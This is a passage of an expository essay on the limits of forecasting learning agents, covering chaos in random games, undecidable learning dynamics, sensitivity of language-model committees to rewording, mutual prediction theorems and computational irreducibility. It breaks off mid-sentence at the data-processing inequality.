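Rock-paper-scissors could be an unusual game. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can arise even when each player has only two moves, but such examples don't show how often it happens. To find out, Galla and Farmer generated random games in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). Each game had two players with 50 moves each. Galla and Farmer drew both players' payoffs for all 2,500 pairs of moves from a bell curve and kept them fixed while the players learned. The players used scores and fading memory, much as in Sato and Crutchfield's model.

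The outcome depended mainly on how long the players remembered and how far their interests conflicted. When they forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss, their strategies usually settled. When they remembered for a long time and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies usually kept changing, in cycles or chaotically. The most complex chaos appeared when memory was long and the payoffs were moderately opposed, and Galla and Farmer write that they don't know why. In one such run, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷², and moves that had almost never been played for long periods suddenly became common.

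Forgetting helps play settle because it gradually erases the effect of the starting strategies. In large random two-player zero-sum games, any amount of forgetting makes learning settle. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer's players, who behaved chaotically, were also in a zero-sum game, but they forgot nothing.

More players make settling harder. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated when learning stops converging on a single resting point, for games in which each player has a very large number of moves. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only when

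α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718, α is the rate of forgetting and β is how strongly players favour higher-scoring moves, measured on a scale that allows for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for 2 players, 4.9 for 10 and 16.4 for 100. A hundred players must therefore forget about ten times as fast as two, relative to how strongly they react, if their play is to settle. With many players, nearly the same threshold applies when their interests conflict.

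If the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together and their memory is long, their strategies do settle, but there are several possible resting points, and the start determines which one they reach. This is easier to forecast. A forecaster may pick the wrong resting point if the start lies near the border between two of them, but she will make no further errors once play has settled. Shared interests don't always prevent chaos, though. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a model in which strongly aligned agents learn in steps of fixed size, their behavior becomes chaotic, and they keep failing to coordinate. Even averaged over time, they do worse than at the equilibrium, unlike the players in Sato, Akiyama and Farmer's zero-sum game.

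The formula in Sanders and colleagues gives the point where play stops settling, but chaos doesn't always begin there. Their evidence for chaos came from simulations with at most five players, because the payoff tables grow so fast. A game with 10 players and 10 possible moves each needs a hundred billion numbers. They counted a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor started to repeat itself within 500,000 steps. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so this test may slightly overstate how common lasting chaos is.

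We also don't know how much random games resemble real ones. In a random game, a player's payoff changes unpredictably whenever any other player changes moves. On a wheat exchange, a trader cares mostly about the price, and hardly at all about which of her rivals sold. Games with so much structure are a tiny fraction of all possible games, so a result about the typical random game needn't apply to them. Galla and Farmer did compare the settings for how their model's players learn with estimates from experiments on people. They concluded that real decision-making may well lie near or inside the chaotic region, though most of those experiments used games with few moves.

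Chaos with many dimensions also rules out a common way of forecasting without a model, which is to search the record for moments that resembled the present and see what followed. This can work in a simple chaotic system, but in a system with dozens of dimensions, close matches are so rare that no reasonable amount of data contains enough of them. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play, though the trader with a perfect model doesn't need to find matches in the record.

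### A game that can run any program

Some questions about learners have no general method of solution even for a forecaster who, like Laplace's demon, knows the exact state.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) took the first step towards this result in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*. They proved that, with a suitable payoff table, replicator dynamics in a two-player game can approximate almost any smooth system arbitrarily closely. As an example, they built a game in which the players' strategies follow Lorenz's 1963 convection equations.

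A year later, *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) showed how to make the players carry out computations. A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules, and stops if it reaches a halting state. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

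The proof starts from a system of equations, built by other mathematicians, that moves a point around a 17-dimensional sphere. The point's starting position encodes a program and its input, and its path carries out the program step by step. The path enters a certain region of the sphere if and only if the program halts with a certain output. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations to the space around the sphere so that every path that starts off the sphere is drawn towards it, then shifted the system so that all coordinates stay positive. The resulting equations are of a kind that ecologists use for competing species. A theorem from their 2021 paper converts such equations exactly into replicator dynamics for two players with the same payoffs and the same starting strategy.

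The players' strategies therefore enter a particular region if and only if the program halts. Anyone with a general method for telling whether play ever reaches a given region could use it to tell whether any given program halts, which no general method can do. The question of whether play reaches a given region is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

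The proof depends on asking whether play will ever reach the region. A forecaster who knows the exact starting strategies can compute where play will be after 100 units of time. If it hasn't reached the region by then, she can run the calculation for another 100 units, and so on. But she has no general way to tell whether it will ever get there. Unlike chaos, the theorem doesn't limit how many days or weeks ahead she can forecast.

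The proof also doesn't establish whether typical games are undecidable. One specially built game is enough to prove that no method works for all games, and that game may be enormous. The upper limit in the proof is about 10¹⁷ moves per player, though Andrade and colleagues think a much smaller game would probably be enough. They note that the question may be decidable for particular games. In rock-paper-scissors where ties are worth nothing, for example, the learners circle forever, and we can work out which regions they cross. The proof doesn't estimate the share of games that are undecidable, which could be tiny.

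Andrade and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether learners reach an equilibrium, because this is a special case of asking whether play reaches a region. That conclusion needs its own proof, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. Their theorem also applies to learning in continuous time, whereas most learning programs adjust in steps. For one common stepwise method, they showed only that it can simulate programs whose running time has a known limit.

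### Committees that can be rerun

Researchers can rerun a group of language models with one small change to see what would have happened, which nobody can do with a real wheat exchange. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. If researchers always take the token with the highest score, and control the hardware and software closely enough, the same input gives the same text every time, so a copy of the language model is a perfect model of it in the strict sense.

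Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran committees of five agents, all using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The committees discussed 12 policy problems, each with three options, in fields such as health, immigration and climate. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received the problem and a record of recent arguments, wrote its own argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option. When the researchers repeated a run exactly, the discussion was identical.

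The researchers then varied only the wording and formatting of the problems, using 20 versions of each: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options were the same in every version. The committees' average preferences still drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. The effect was especially large in four of the twelve problems.

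Some of this sensitivity comes from the individual models. When Shimao and colleagues asked the same agents for independent judgements, rewording could still change the outcome, but often less than after 20 rounds of discussion. Discussion seems to magnify differences that the wording has already produced. In a second set of experiments, with commercial models, cutting the record of earlier arguments from 15 to 3 slowed the drift in all four problems, which suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing one another's arguments.

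These commercial committees produced different discussions from identical inputs, even though the researchers had set the models' deliberate randomness to zero. The make-up of the committee affected how fast the runs separated. For one health problem, the fitted growth rates imply that the average distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold between rounds 3 and 20 in a uniform committee without assigned roles, and about fivefold in a committee of models from four companies. Assigning roles sped up the separation in the uniform committee but slowed it in the mixed one.

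These growth rates are modest compared with the pinball game, where an error grows fivefold with every bounce. The committees' recommendations can change easily because each committee has to choose one of three options, and when two options are close, a small shift in preferences is enough to change the choice. Shimao and colleagues say they haven't proved that the committees are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Rewording a sentence is not a vanishingly small change, and 20 rounds are too few to establish a long-run average growth rate.

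### Where a small difference becomes a different word

In the fish pond, every small error persists and usually grows. By contrast, when a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, a small disturbance doesn't affect the text if that token leads by a wide margin. But if the top two tokens are nearly tied, the disturbance can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from a different text.

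Even rounding errors can matter at such points. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that tiny disturbances either die out in the first layers of a model or grow rapidly. They took an input for which two tokens were almost exactly tied and shifted it in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The top-ranked token differed between neighbouring steps about 16 per cent of the time.

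*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tests where a disturbance can change the text of a five-agent committee's discussion about how to pay for health care. The researchers replayed a discussion up to a chosen token, disturbed the numbers inside the model once and let it continue. When the model's top choices for the next token were nearly tied, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 per cent), including control trials with zero disturbance. When one choice was clearly ahead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials. In a further check on five other policy problems, it changed in 3 of 1,820 trials where one choice was clearly ahead, all with the largest disturbance.

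The largest disturbances were as big as the signal they disturbed, so the overall rate doesn't show how often ordinary computer errors would change a discussion. If the two largest sizes are left out, the text changed in 3.7 per cent of trials at nearly tied tokens (142 of 3,840) and still in none at clear-cut ones. The direction of the disturbance mattered too. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed the signal towards the second-placed token, the text changed in 43 per cent of trials, and when they pushed it the other way, the text changed in 2.5 per cent.

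Many of the changed words did not affect the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 altered discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision differed in three of those. They chose these cases from discussions that had already changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed word changes a decision. They also didn't compare the committee with a single model writing on its own, which may be just as sensitive.

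An exact copy of such a committee, running on identical equipment, would predict it perfectly. A copy that differs only in its rounding errors could match the original for a long time and then diverge at a word where the top two candidates have nearly equal scores. The scores give a forecaster some warning, because they show where these near ties occur.

### When a partner changes an agent's behaviour

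Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, used two identical copies of GPT-2 to test whether a forecaster can learn how an agent behaves by watching it alone. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, before developers began training language models to follow instructions. This version has only 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Qwen model in the committees has more than fifty times as many, and leading models in 2026 are far larger than that.

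Each copy wrote for 200 rounds, and a program sorted its output into three classes. One class, D, made up about 4 per cent of a copy's output when it wrote alone. When one copy received the other's messages, D rose to about 25 per cent of the receiver's output, even though the sender produced hardly any D. When the messages went the other way, the other copy changed instead, and when both copies received messages, both changed.

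The effect didn't depend on a live exchange. A recording of a third copy's messages raised D about as much as a live sender did, whereas giving the receiver more of its own earlier text had little effect. Message order also mattered, since GPT-2 gave very different answers to five fixed questions when their order was reversed.

A recording works as well as a live partner, so the experiment shows how strongly the model responds to its input but gives little evidence about feedback between agents. A forecaster who had only watched GPT-2 alone would have been wrong about the pair, but would have done much better after testing it on messages like those it would receive. The size of the effect may also be specific to such a weak model. At the setting with the least randomness, the sender failed to produce usable text far more often than the receiver, so incoming messages partly got a stuck model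 going again. Li and colleagues report that the main difference remained after they excluded the failures.

### Groups that converge

Interaction can also make a group easier to predict. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three language models talk with no set topic, goal or roles. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They converted every ten rounds of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between these lists, where 0 means the same content and 1 means unrelated content.

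The conversations moved away from their starting point at first, then stayed in a narrow range. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.19 away from the first ten. Separate conversations also stayed fairly close to one another, though the models kept using new words. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways of restoring variety, including more random word choice, larger groups, mixtures of different models and new ideas from outside every 30 rounds. None worked reliably. Training a model to produce more varied text made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

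This convergence makes some prediction possible. Using only the first 50 rounds, a simple formula predicted how far from its starting point a conversation would level off, with an average error of 0.06. That is useful but rough, since the typical distance was only about 0.19. A single model that kept responding to its own text showed much the same pattern as a group. In this respect, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, a forecaster could have learned a good deal about a group by studying one agent alone.

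These results are compatible with the committee results because the two teams measured different things. Kong and colleagues tracked the general content of open-ended talk, while Shimao and colleagues tracked a choice between three options. Two committees can discuss health care with nearly the same arguments and vocabulary and still recommend different plans. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict the general content of a committee's discussion for hundreds of rounds and still be wrong about how it will vote in round 20.

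## Can agents that predict one another all be right?

So far the forecaster has been outside the group being forecast. A researcher who reruns a committee of language models on identical equipment can forecast its vote exactly, as long as the committee never reads the forecast. The wheat trader, by contrast, is forecasting rivals who are also forecasting her, and each side acts on what it expects.

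*Matching pennies* is the simplest game with this problem. Alice and Bob each put down a penny at the same time, with heads or tails showing. If the coins match, Alice wins a point from Bob, and if they differ, Bob wins a point from her. Suppose a newspaper announces that Alice will play heads, and both players believe it. Bob then plays tails. Alice can work that out, so she plays tails too, and the newspaper is wrong. An announcement that she will play tails fails in the same way, and so does any definite forecast about Bob.

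A forecast that each player will choose heads half the time can stay correct even after both players see it. It describes a *mixed strategy*, which gives some probability to more than one move. If Alice plays heads 60 per cent of the time, Bob can win 60 per cent of the rounds by always playing tails. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both play heads half the time. A hare that dodges left or right at random is hard to catch for the same reason. But neither player has to randomise. Against an opponent who plays 50:50, every strategy earns the same on average, so Alice loses nothing by always playing heads unless Bob notices.

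At the equilibrium both players forecast each other correctly, but neither forecast has any skill, because neither player can improve on the baseline for the next coin, which is the long-run share of heads. They can't do better because their interests are opposed. Drivers, by contrast, all benefit from keeping to the same side. If they expect one another to keep left, they do keep left, and all of them can make definite forecasts that come true.

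### Defying a forecast

In 1950 Karl Popper claimed that even a calculating machine that obeys classical physics cannot predict all of its own future, because a full prediction would have to include the result of a calculation it has not finished. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can forecast the whole course of history either, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can state today what they will only discover tomorrow.

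Michael Scriven applied the argument to predicting other people in 1965. He imagined someone who wants above all to do the opposite of what a predictor expects. If this person has the same facts, laws and computing power as the predictor, she can repeat the predictor's calculation, read off the answer and do something else. Scriven concluded that human choices are in one respect unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true.

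A year later, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. Scriven had assumed without argument that the predictor and the defier could both have all the time they needed at once. To succeed, each must finish a calculation that covers everything the other does, including the other's calculation. If each needs a minute more than the other, they can't both have enough time. Either one can still succeed against any given opponent if it is fast enough.

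Their reply works only for forecasts that the defier doesn't see. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to a computer so that the lamp stays dark whenever the computer displays "light" and lights up whenever it displays "dark". No definite forecast on the display can be right, however fast the computer is. A forecast about the same lamp can easily be right if it is kept in a sealed envelope.

### Public forecasts that come true

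Economists worried that public forecasts of prices might all fail like the one on the display. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that they need not. Suppose that farmers read a forecast of Friday's wheat price and bring more wheat to market when the forecast is higher, so that a forecast of F leads to an actual price of 300 − 0.5F. If the forecast is 300, farmers bring so much wheat that the price is only 150. But a forecaster who allows for the effect of her own announcement can forecast 200, and the price will be 200.

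Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that agents' reactions to it produce the value it predicted. One exists whenever prices stay between zero and some maximum and the actual price changes continuously with the forecast. A forecast of zero can't be above the actual price, and a forecast of the maximum can't be below it. As the forecast rises from zero to the maximum, it must therefore equal the actual price at some point. This argument doesn't work for definite forecasts in matching pennies because there is nothing between heads and tails. Allowing forecasts to be probabilities adds values in between, and the fixed point is 50:50.

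The result shows that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it, which requires knowing how people will react. There may also be more than one correct forecast. If a trusted newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a prediction that the bank is safe may keep it safe. Either forecast would then be correct, so the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

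### Rational players who never learn

In ordinary matching pennies, each player knows what the other wants. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies the case where they don't. In its example, the players bet snacks instead of money. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone. If both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. They play once a day forever, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

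The theorem has three premises. The first is that the game starts as a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives some probability to every move, as in matching pennies, and a small random amount is then added to each payoff. These amounts are drawn once, from a continuous range, before play begins. The players know the range and the odds, but each sees only their own payoffs.

Rationality here means that each player always chooses what earns the most given their forecast, even if the difference is tiny. Players may care about future rounds as much or as little as they like, provided that a distant round counts for less than one today.

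Finally, the players learn about each other only by watching the moves. They may begin with any beliefs and use any learning rule.

Foster and Young also set a fairly lenient standard for success. A player has to predict only how likely the opponent was to choose each move, not the move itself. The player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error in these probabilities shrinks to zero over time, which allows for occasional bad forecasts. Even so, if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never comes close to an equilibrium.

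The reasoning is simplest when the players care only about today. If Alice is sure to play heads and Bob forecasts well, he will play tails. But if Alice also forecasts well, she will expect tails and won't play heads. So both can forecast well only if at least one of them is mixing, and a strictly rational player mixes only when both moves are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose each result is worth 1 or −1 to Alice, except that a match on heads is worth 1.03. Her two moves are equally good only if she thinks Bob will play heads with a probability of exactly 2/4.03, about 49.6 per cent. If her forecast differs from this even at the tenth decimal place, she plays one move for certain.

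Her forecast on day 11 can depend only on what she has seen. Ten days of play have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, so her learning rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts for that day. Each forecast would make her two moves equally good only if her payoff had one exact value. A payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of matching any of these values, and the same holds on every later day. She is therefore never indifferent between her moves, so she never mixes them. Bob never mixes his either, so on any given day at least one of them is forecasting badly.

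Patient players make the proof harder, because they could use threats and promises to settle into a predictable pattern. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would rule this out. The game is so close to zero-sum that two players with accurate forecasts can't both expect to win much. Each must expect to roughly break even, which requires both to randomize for many rounds in a row, since otherwise one of them would take the chance to win. But players randomize only while they are indifferent between their actions, and for almost all payoffs they are not indifferent for that long.

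The theorem limits what the players can learn about each other, but an outsider may do better by predicting how often they make each move. Suppose each player assumes the other will play heads as often as in the past, and responds to that. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches its equilibrium value. A spectator could forecast next year's share of heads well even if both players misjudged each other's move tomorrow.

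How far the result applies to real people depends mostly on the assumption that players are strictly rational. If a tiny difference in payoff shifted a player's choice only slightly, she would still play close to 50:50, and an opponent who forecast 50:50 would be nearly right. The result is also weaker for games in general. Foster and Young extend the theorem to all finite games if the random amounts come from a bell curve, but in that case they show only that learning fails with some positive probability, which may be very small.

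### A grain of truth

An earlier theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. A *Bayesian* player starts with a probability for each strategy that an opponent might be using and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero.

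The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose Alice believes that Bob tosses a biased coin each day to choose his move, and she tries to learn the bias, while Bob believes the same of her. On almost any day, each player's estimate makes one move better than the other, so each plays that move for certain instead of tossing a coin. Neither player's beliefs ever included what the other was really doing. John Nachbar showed that the problem is general. In many games, no set of strategies both meets a list of reasonable-looking conditions and contains good responses to the beliefs that players hold about it.

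*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that players can hold true beliefs about one another when their strategies come from certain small sets. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen day, or until someone else defects, and defect from then on. If Alice thinks Bob will probably defect on day 100, her best plan is to defect on day 99. That plan is also in the set, so their beliefs about each other can be true.

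Wyeth and colleagues want a set that includes every strategy a computer could follow, but this creates an infinite regress. Alice's program chooses her move by running Bob's program, which runs Alice's, and so on, so neither program ever finishes. Their solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can consult about the behaviour of other programs, including those that also consult it. A program submits a question such as "is the chance that this program plays heads above one half?" The oracle returns yes if the chance is above one half and no if it is below. If the chance is exactly one half, it may return either answer at random.

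The random answers stop programs from defying the oracle. A software version of Scriven's defier could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to play heads than tails, then play whichever the answer implies is less likely. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program plays heads with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. The oracle's answers are then consistent with the program's behavior, at the same fixed point as in matching pennies.

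With such an oracle, a best response to beliefs about the whole set of strategies also belongs to the set. A player can give every strategy in the set some positive probability, so its beliefs always contain a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Players who repeat a known game eventually come close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up playing roughly 50:50. Wyeth and colleagues also let the game be unknown. The players then need to experiment more than a strict Bayesian would, so each occasionally picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, with the probabilities set by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. In any game that a computer could run, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1. A 2016 conference paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and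 Benya Fallenstein had already solved a version of the problem for unknown games, 23 years after Kalai and Lehrer posed it.

### Why both theorems can be true

Foster and Young prove that the players almost never learn, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that they do. The main difference is that Foster and Young draw the payoffs from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues consider only games that a program can calculate. One could list all programs, and therefore all the payoffs they can calculate. A number drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being on that list. Foster and Young's result holds for almost all payoffs, so every game in Wyeth and colleagues' theorem can be among the exceptions.

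The two theorems also differ in what the players share. Foster and Young's players can hold any beliefs, with nothing to coordinate them, while Wyeth and colleagues give every player the same oracle, which partly determines their beliefs. Some of the programs in a player's beliefs never finish, and the oracle fills in the probabilities they leave blank. It can do this in a way that makes two moves exactly equal in value, which never happens for Foster and Young's players. Nachbar's result doesn't apply either. It requires, among other things, that for every randomized strategy in a set, the set also contains a strategy without randomness that always picks moves the first is reasonably likely to make. The set built with the oracle doesn't meet this condition.

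The new strategies are also *limit-computable*. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on it, even if the program never indicates how close its current guess is. For example, whether another program will ever stop is limit-computable, because one can guess "no", run the program and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess will eventually be right, but while it remains "no", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. A trader who needs a forecast by Friday can't rely on such a calculation. The theorem also gives no bound on how many rounds the players need.

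Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Neither theorem describes a wheat exchange well, since real traders have no oracle and don't calculate their profits exactly. Together, the theorems show that the regress of mutual prediction has a consistent solution, but that players who only watch each other's moves aren't guaranteed to find it.

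Consistent forecasts also don't determine what the players will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma once, each may reason that the other will do whatever it does, and so cooperate. Under standard game theory, both should defect. The copies' forecasts are equally accurate whether both expect defection and defect or both expect cooperation and cooperate. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

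### Simulating a world from inside it

A forecaster who knows a system's exact state and rules may still be too slow to predict it, even if no agent is trying to defy another's predictions. This can happen when the system is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method of predicting it is substantially faster than working through its steps one by one. Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea and conjectured in 1985 that most systems whose behavior looks complicated are computationally irreducible.

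His main examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets the colour of each cell from the three nearest cells in the row before. There are 256 such rules. A pattern that starts from a single black cell can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so working out n rows takes about n² small calculations. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) sorts the rules by whether anyone can skip this work. In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and the pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured in. A forecaster can find the colour of one cell in row 1,000,000 by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, instead of doing about a trillion small calculations.

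Rule 30 and rule 110 look no more complicated when written down, but Zwirn and Delahaye could see no such shortcut for them. They could not prove that none exists, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still describes its examples of irreducible systems as candidates. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that Wolfram does not seem to decide whether an irreducible system has no shortcut or only no known one. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes research suggesting that the answer may also depend on how one writes the problem down.

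Mathematicians have proved that some problems need a certain amount of work. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in n². It follows that no program able to run all other programs can be sped up by more than a small factor, which grows like the square of the logarithm of the running time. So no general method for predicting what programs will do can be much faster than running them. Zwirn and Delahaye also proved that if every way of reaching step n of an individual system has to pass through something close to each of the earlier steps, then no method can be substantially faster than an efficient simulation. It is still a conjecture that rule 30, a wheat exchange or most of nature fits that description.

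These theorems concern how the amount of work grows with n, so someone with a faster computer can still finish first. A copy of a committee of language models that runs on faster chips reaches the vote before the original, even if no shortcut exists.

A faster computer doesn't help when it is part of the system it has to forecast. Suppose a computer in a sealed room must predict every detail of the room an hour ahead. If the room can be in more states than the computer's memory can, some of the room's states must share a description in memory, so the computer can't always record the present in full, let alone the future. It also has to predict its own memory, including the forecast it is still working on. If the room is irreducible, the computer must work through all of the room's steps, including its own, which it can't complete before it takes them.

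The point about memory follows from simple counting and holds for any such room, though a room known to be orderly may have a short description. The point about speed depends on irreducibility, which is unproven for real rooms and false for some. For example, if the room contains only the computer and a stopped clock, the computer can forecast the clock years ahead. The argument also doesn't rule out forecasting one part of the room from another, or forecasting a few chosen quantities.

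Irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos. The fish pond is chaotic, but a forecaster who knew the position θ exactly could multiply it by 2ⁿ, drop the whole-number part and get the density in week n without calculating the weeks in between. With rule 30, she may have to calculate every row even though she knows the starting row exactly and makes no errors. Irreducibility also differs from undecidability, because she can always get the answer for a given row if she waits.

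### Predictors who shape their own data

Forecasters who can't calculate how people will react can try to learn it from experience. Suppose the wheat forecaster publishes last week's price as her forecast. When the price is 300 − 0.5F and she starts 10 too high, her next forecast is 5 too low, the one after is 2.5 too high, and she soon settles at the correct forecast of 200. If the farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 500 − 1.5F, the correct forecast is still 200. But if she starts at 210, the price is 185, and her next two forecasts lead to prices of 222.5 and about 166. Her error grows each week, even though she is learning from accurate data.

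When several agents learn at once, the right answer for each keeps moving. Vidal and Durfee, in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, call this the moving target function problem and give an equation for an agent's chance of being wrong. Take an agent with two possible actions that corrects half of its mistakes at each step and never forgets a correct answer. If the right answers stay fixed, its error halves at every step and tends to zero. Suppose instead that each right answer has a 10 per cent chance of switching at every step because other agents have changed their behaviour. The equation then becomes

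new error = 0.4 × old error + 0.1

and the error settles at one sixth. The agent is as good a learner as before, but it will be wrong about 17 per cent of the time for as long as the others keep changing at that rate.

Machine learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that influence what they forecast, such as when a traffic app sends drivers away from a road it predicts will be busy. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies many predictors at once. Each predicts an outcome, such as a share price, from the same few signals, which it gives weights that add up to 1. When predictors rely on a signal, their trades weaken its connection with the price, and predictors with more capital weaken it more. After each round, every predictor shifts some weight towards the signals that would have reduced its error.

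This model has exactly one set of weights at which every predictor does as well as possible, given the prices they jointly produce. Those weights also give the lowest total error. Piliouras and Yu prove that the predictors reach them if they adjust slowly enough. They also prove that, for any fixed speed of adjustment, chaos appears once the predictors' combined influence is large enough, whether that influence belongs to many small predictors or a single large one. Adding predictors can therefore make a group chaotic even if each one adjusts slowly.

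One of their examples has two signals, and the best weight on the first is 0.7. Close to that point, each round multiplies a predictor's error by

1 − 4.2 × η × (1 + L)

where η is the speed of adjustment and L is the combined influence. The error shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1. With L = 14 and η = 0.05 it is −2.15, so every correction overshoots to more than twice the original distance, and in the simulation the weights jump about chaotically. Halving the speed makes it about −0.58, and the error dies away. At the original speed, the predictors could settle only if their combined influence stayed below about 8.5.

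The proof of chaos is narrower than the simulations may suggest. It covers only predictors that all start with the same weights and adjust at the same speed. It also establishes Li-Yorke chaos, named after Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, in which a large collection of starting points have paths that repeatedly come together and separate. A system can have this property even if nearly every starting point leads to a simple cycle. In the simulation, though, irregular behaviour appeared from an ordinary starting point and persisted when the predictors had only noisy estimates of how to improve.

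Predictors can also make their surroundings easier to predict. Hübler and Pines (1993), in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, simulated two agents in a world that follows the fish pond's rule, with random noise and a slowly drifting growth parameter. Each agent fitted a curve to recent observations and used it to forecast the next ones. It could also push the world towards a pattern it chose, and it kept a change to its method only if its forecasts improved.

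An agent alone predicted best when it took control, because a world that follows the agent's chosen pattern is easier to forecast than one left to itself. A second agent that only watched also predicted better, because the world had become more regular. Hübler and Pines call this a leader–follower relationship. When both agents tried to control the world at the same time, it usually followed the more complicated of their two patterns. The agent whose pattern prevailed forecast as well as it would have alone. The other agent made much larger errors, so it tended to give up control and go back to following.

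None of these arrangements was permanent, because Hübler and Pines had programmed the agents to keep trying new methods however well they were doing. The arrangement that lasted longest had a leader whose pattern was on the border between regular and chaotic. The follower could override a simple pattern with a more complicated one, and it forecast a chaotic pattern so badly that it soon tried to take control itself. Hübler and Pines describe their simulation as a toy model, and it leaves out any resources that control would use. An agent could detect an active rival only by trying to take control and failing, and it could not detect a rival that only watched.

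## What is lost when agents meet only through intermediaries?

The wheat trader sees much less of her rivals than a player in matching pennies, who sees every coin the other player puts down. A mill's manager checks the silos and decides how much to buy, a broker places the order, the order moves the price, and the trader reads the price on a screen. She can't observe the silos or the manager's thinking directly, so she can learn about them only through the price.

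*Mediation* is influence that passes from one part of a system to another only through something in between. Let X be the mill's stocks, M the price and Y the trader's forecast. The price mediates between X and Y if, for anyone who knows M, X and Y are independent:

P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M)

The left side is the probability of a forecast given both the price and the stocks, and the right side is its probability given the price alone. At a price of 210, for example, the trader is just as likely to forecast a rise when the silos are full as when they are empty. Mathematicians write this as X → M → Y and call it a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

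Messages mediate between people who never meet. Institutions do too, as when a bank's savers and borrowers affect one another only through the interest rates it sets. Ants influence one another through a shared environment when they leave and follow scent trails. In each case, M must include every channel through which the agents affect one another. If the trader's cousin drives a lorry for the mill and gossips, M has to include the gossip as well as the price.

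### Three bits behind a one-bit signal

The *mutual information* I(X;M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about X, on average. For any chain X → M → Y, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

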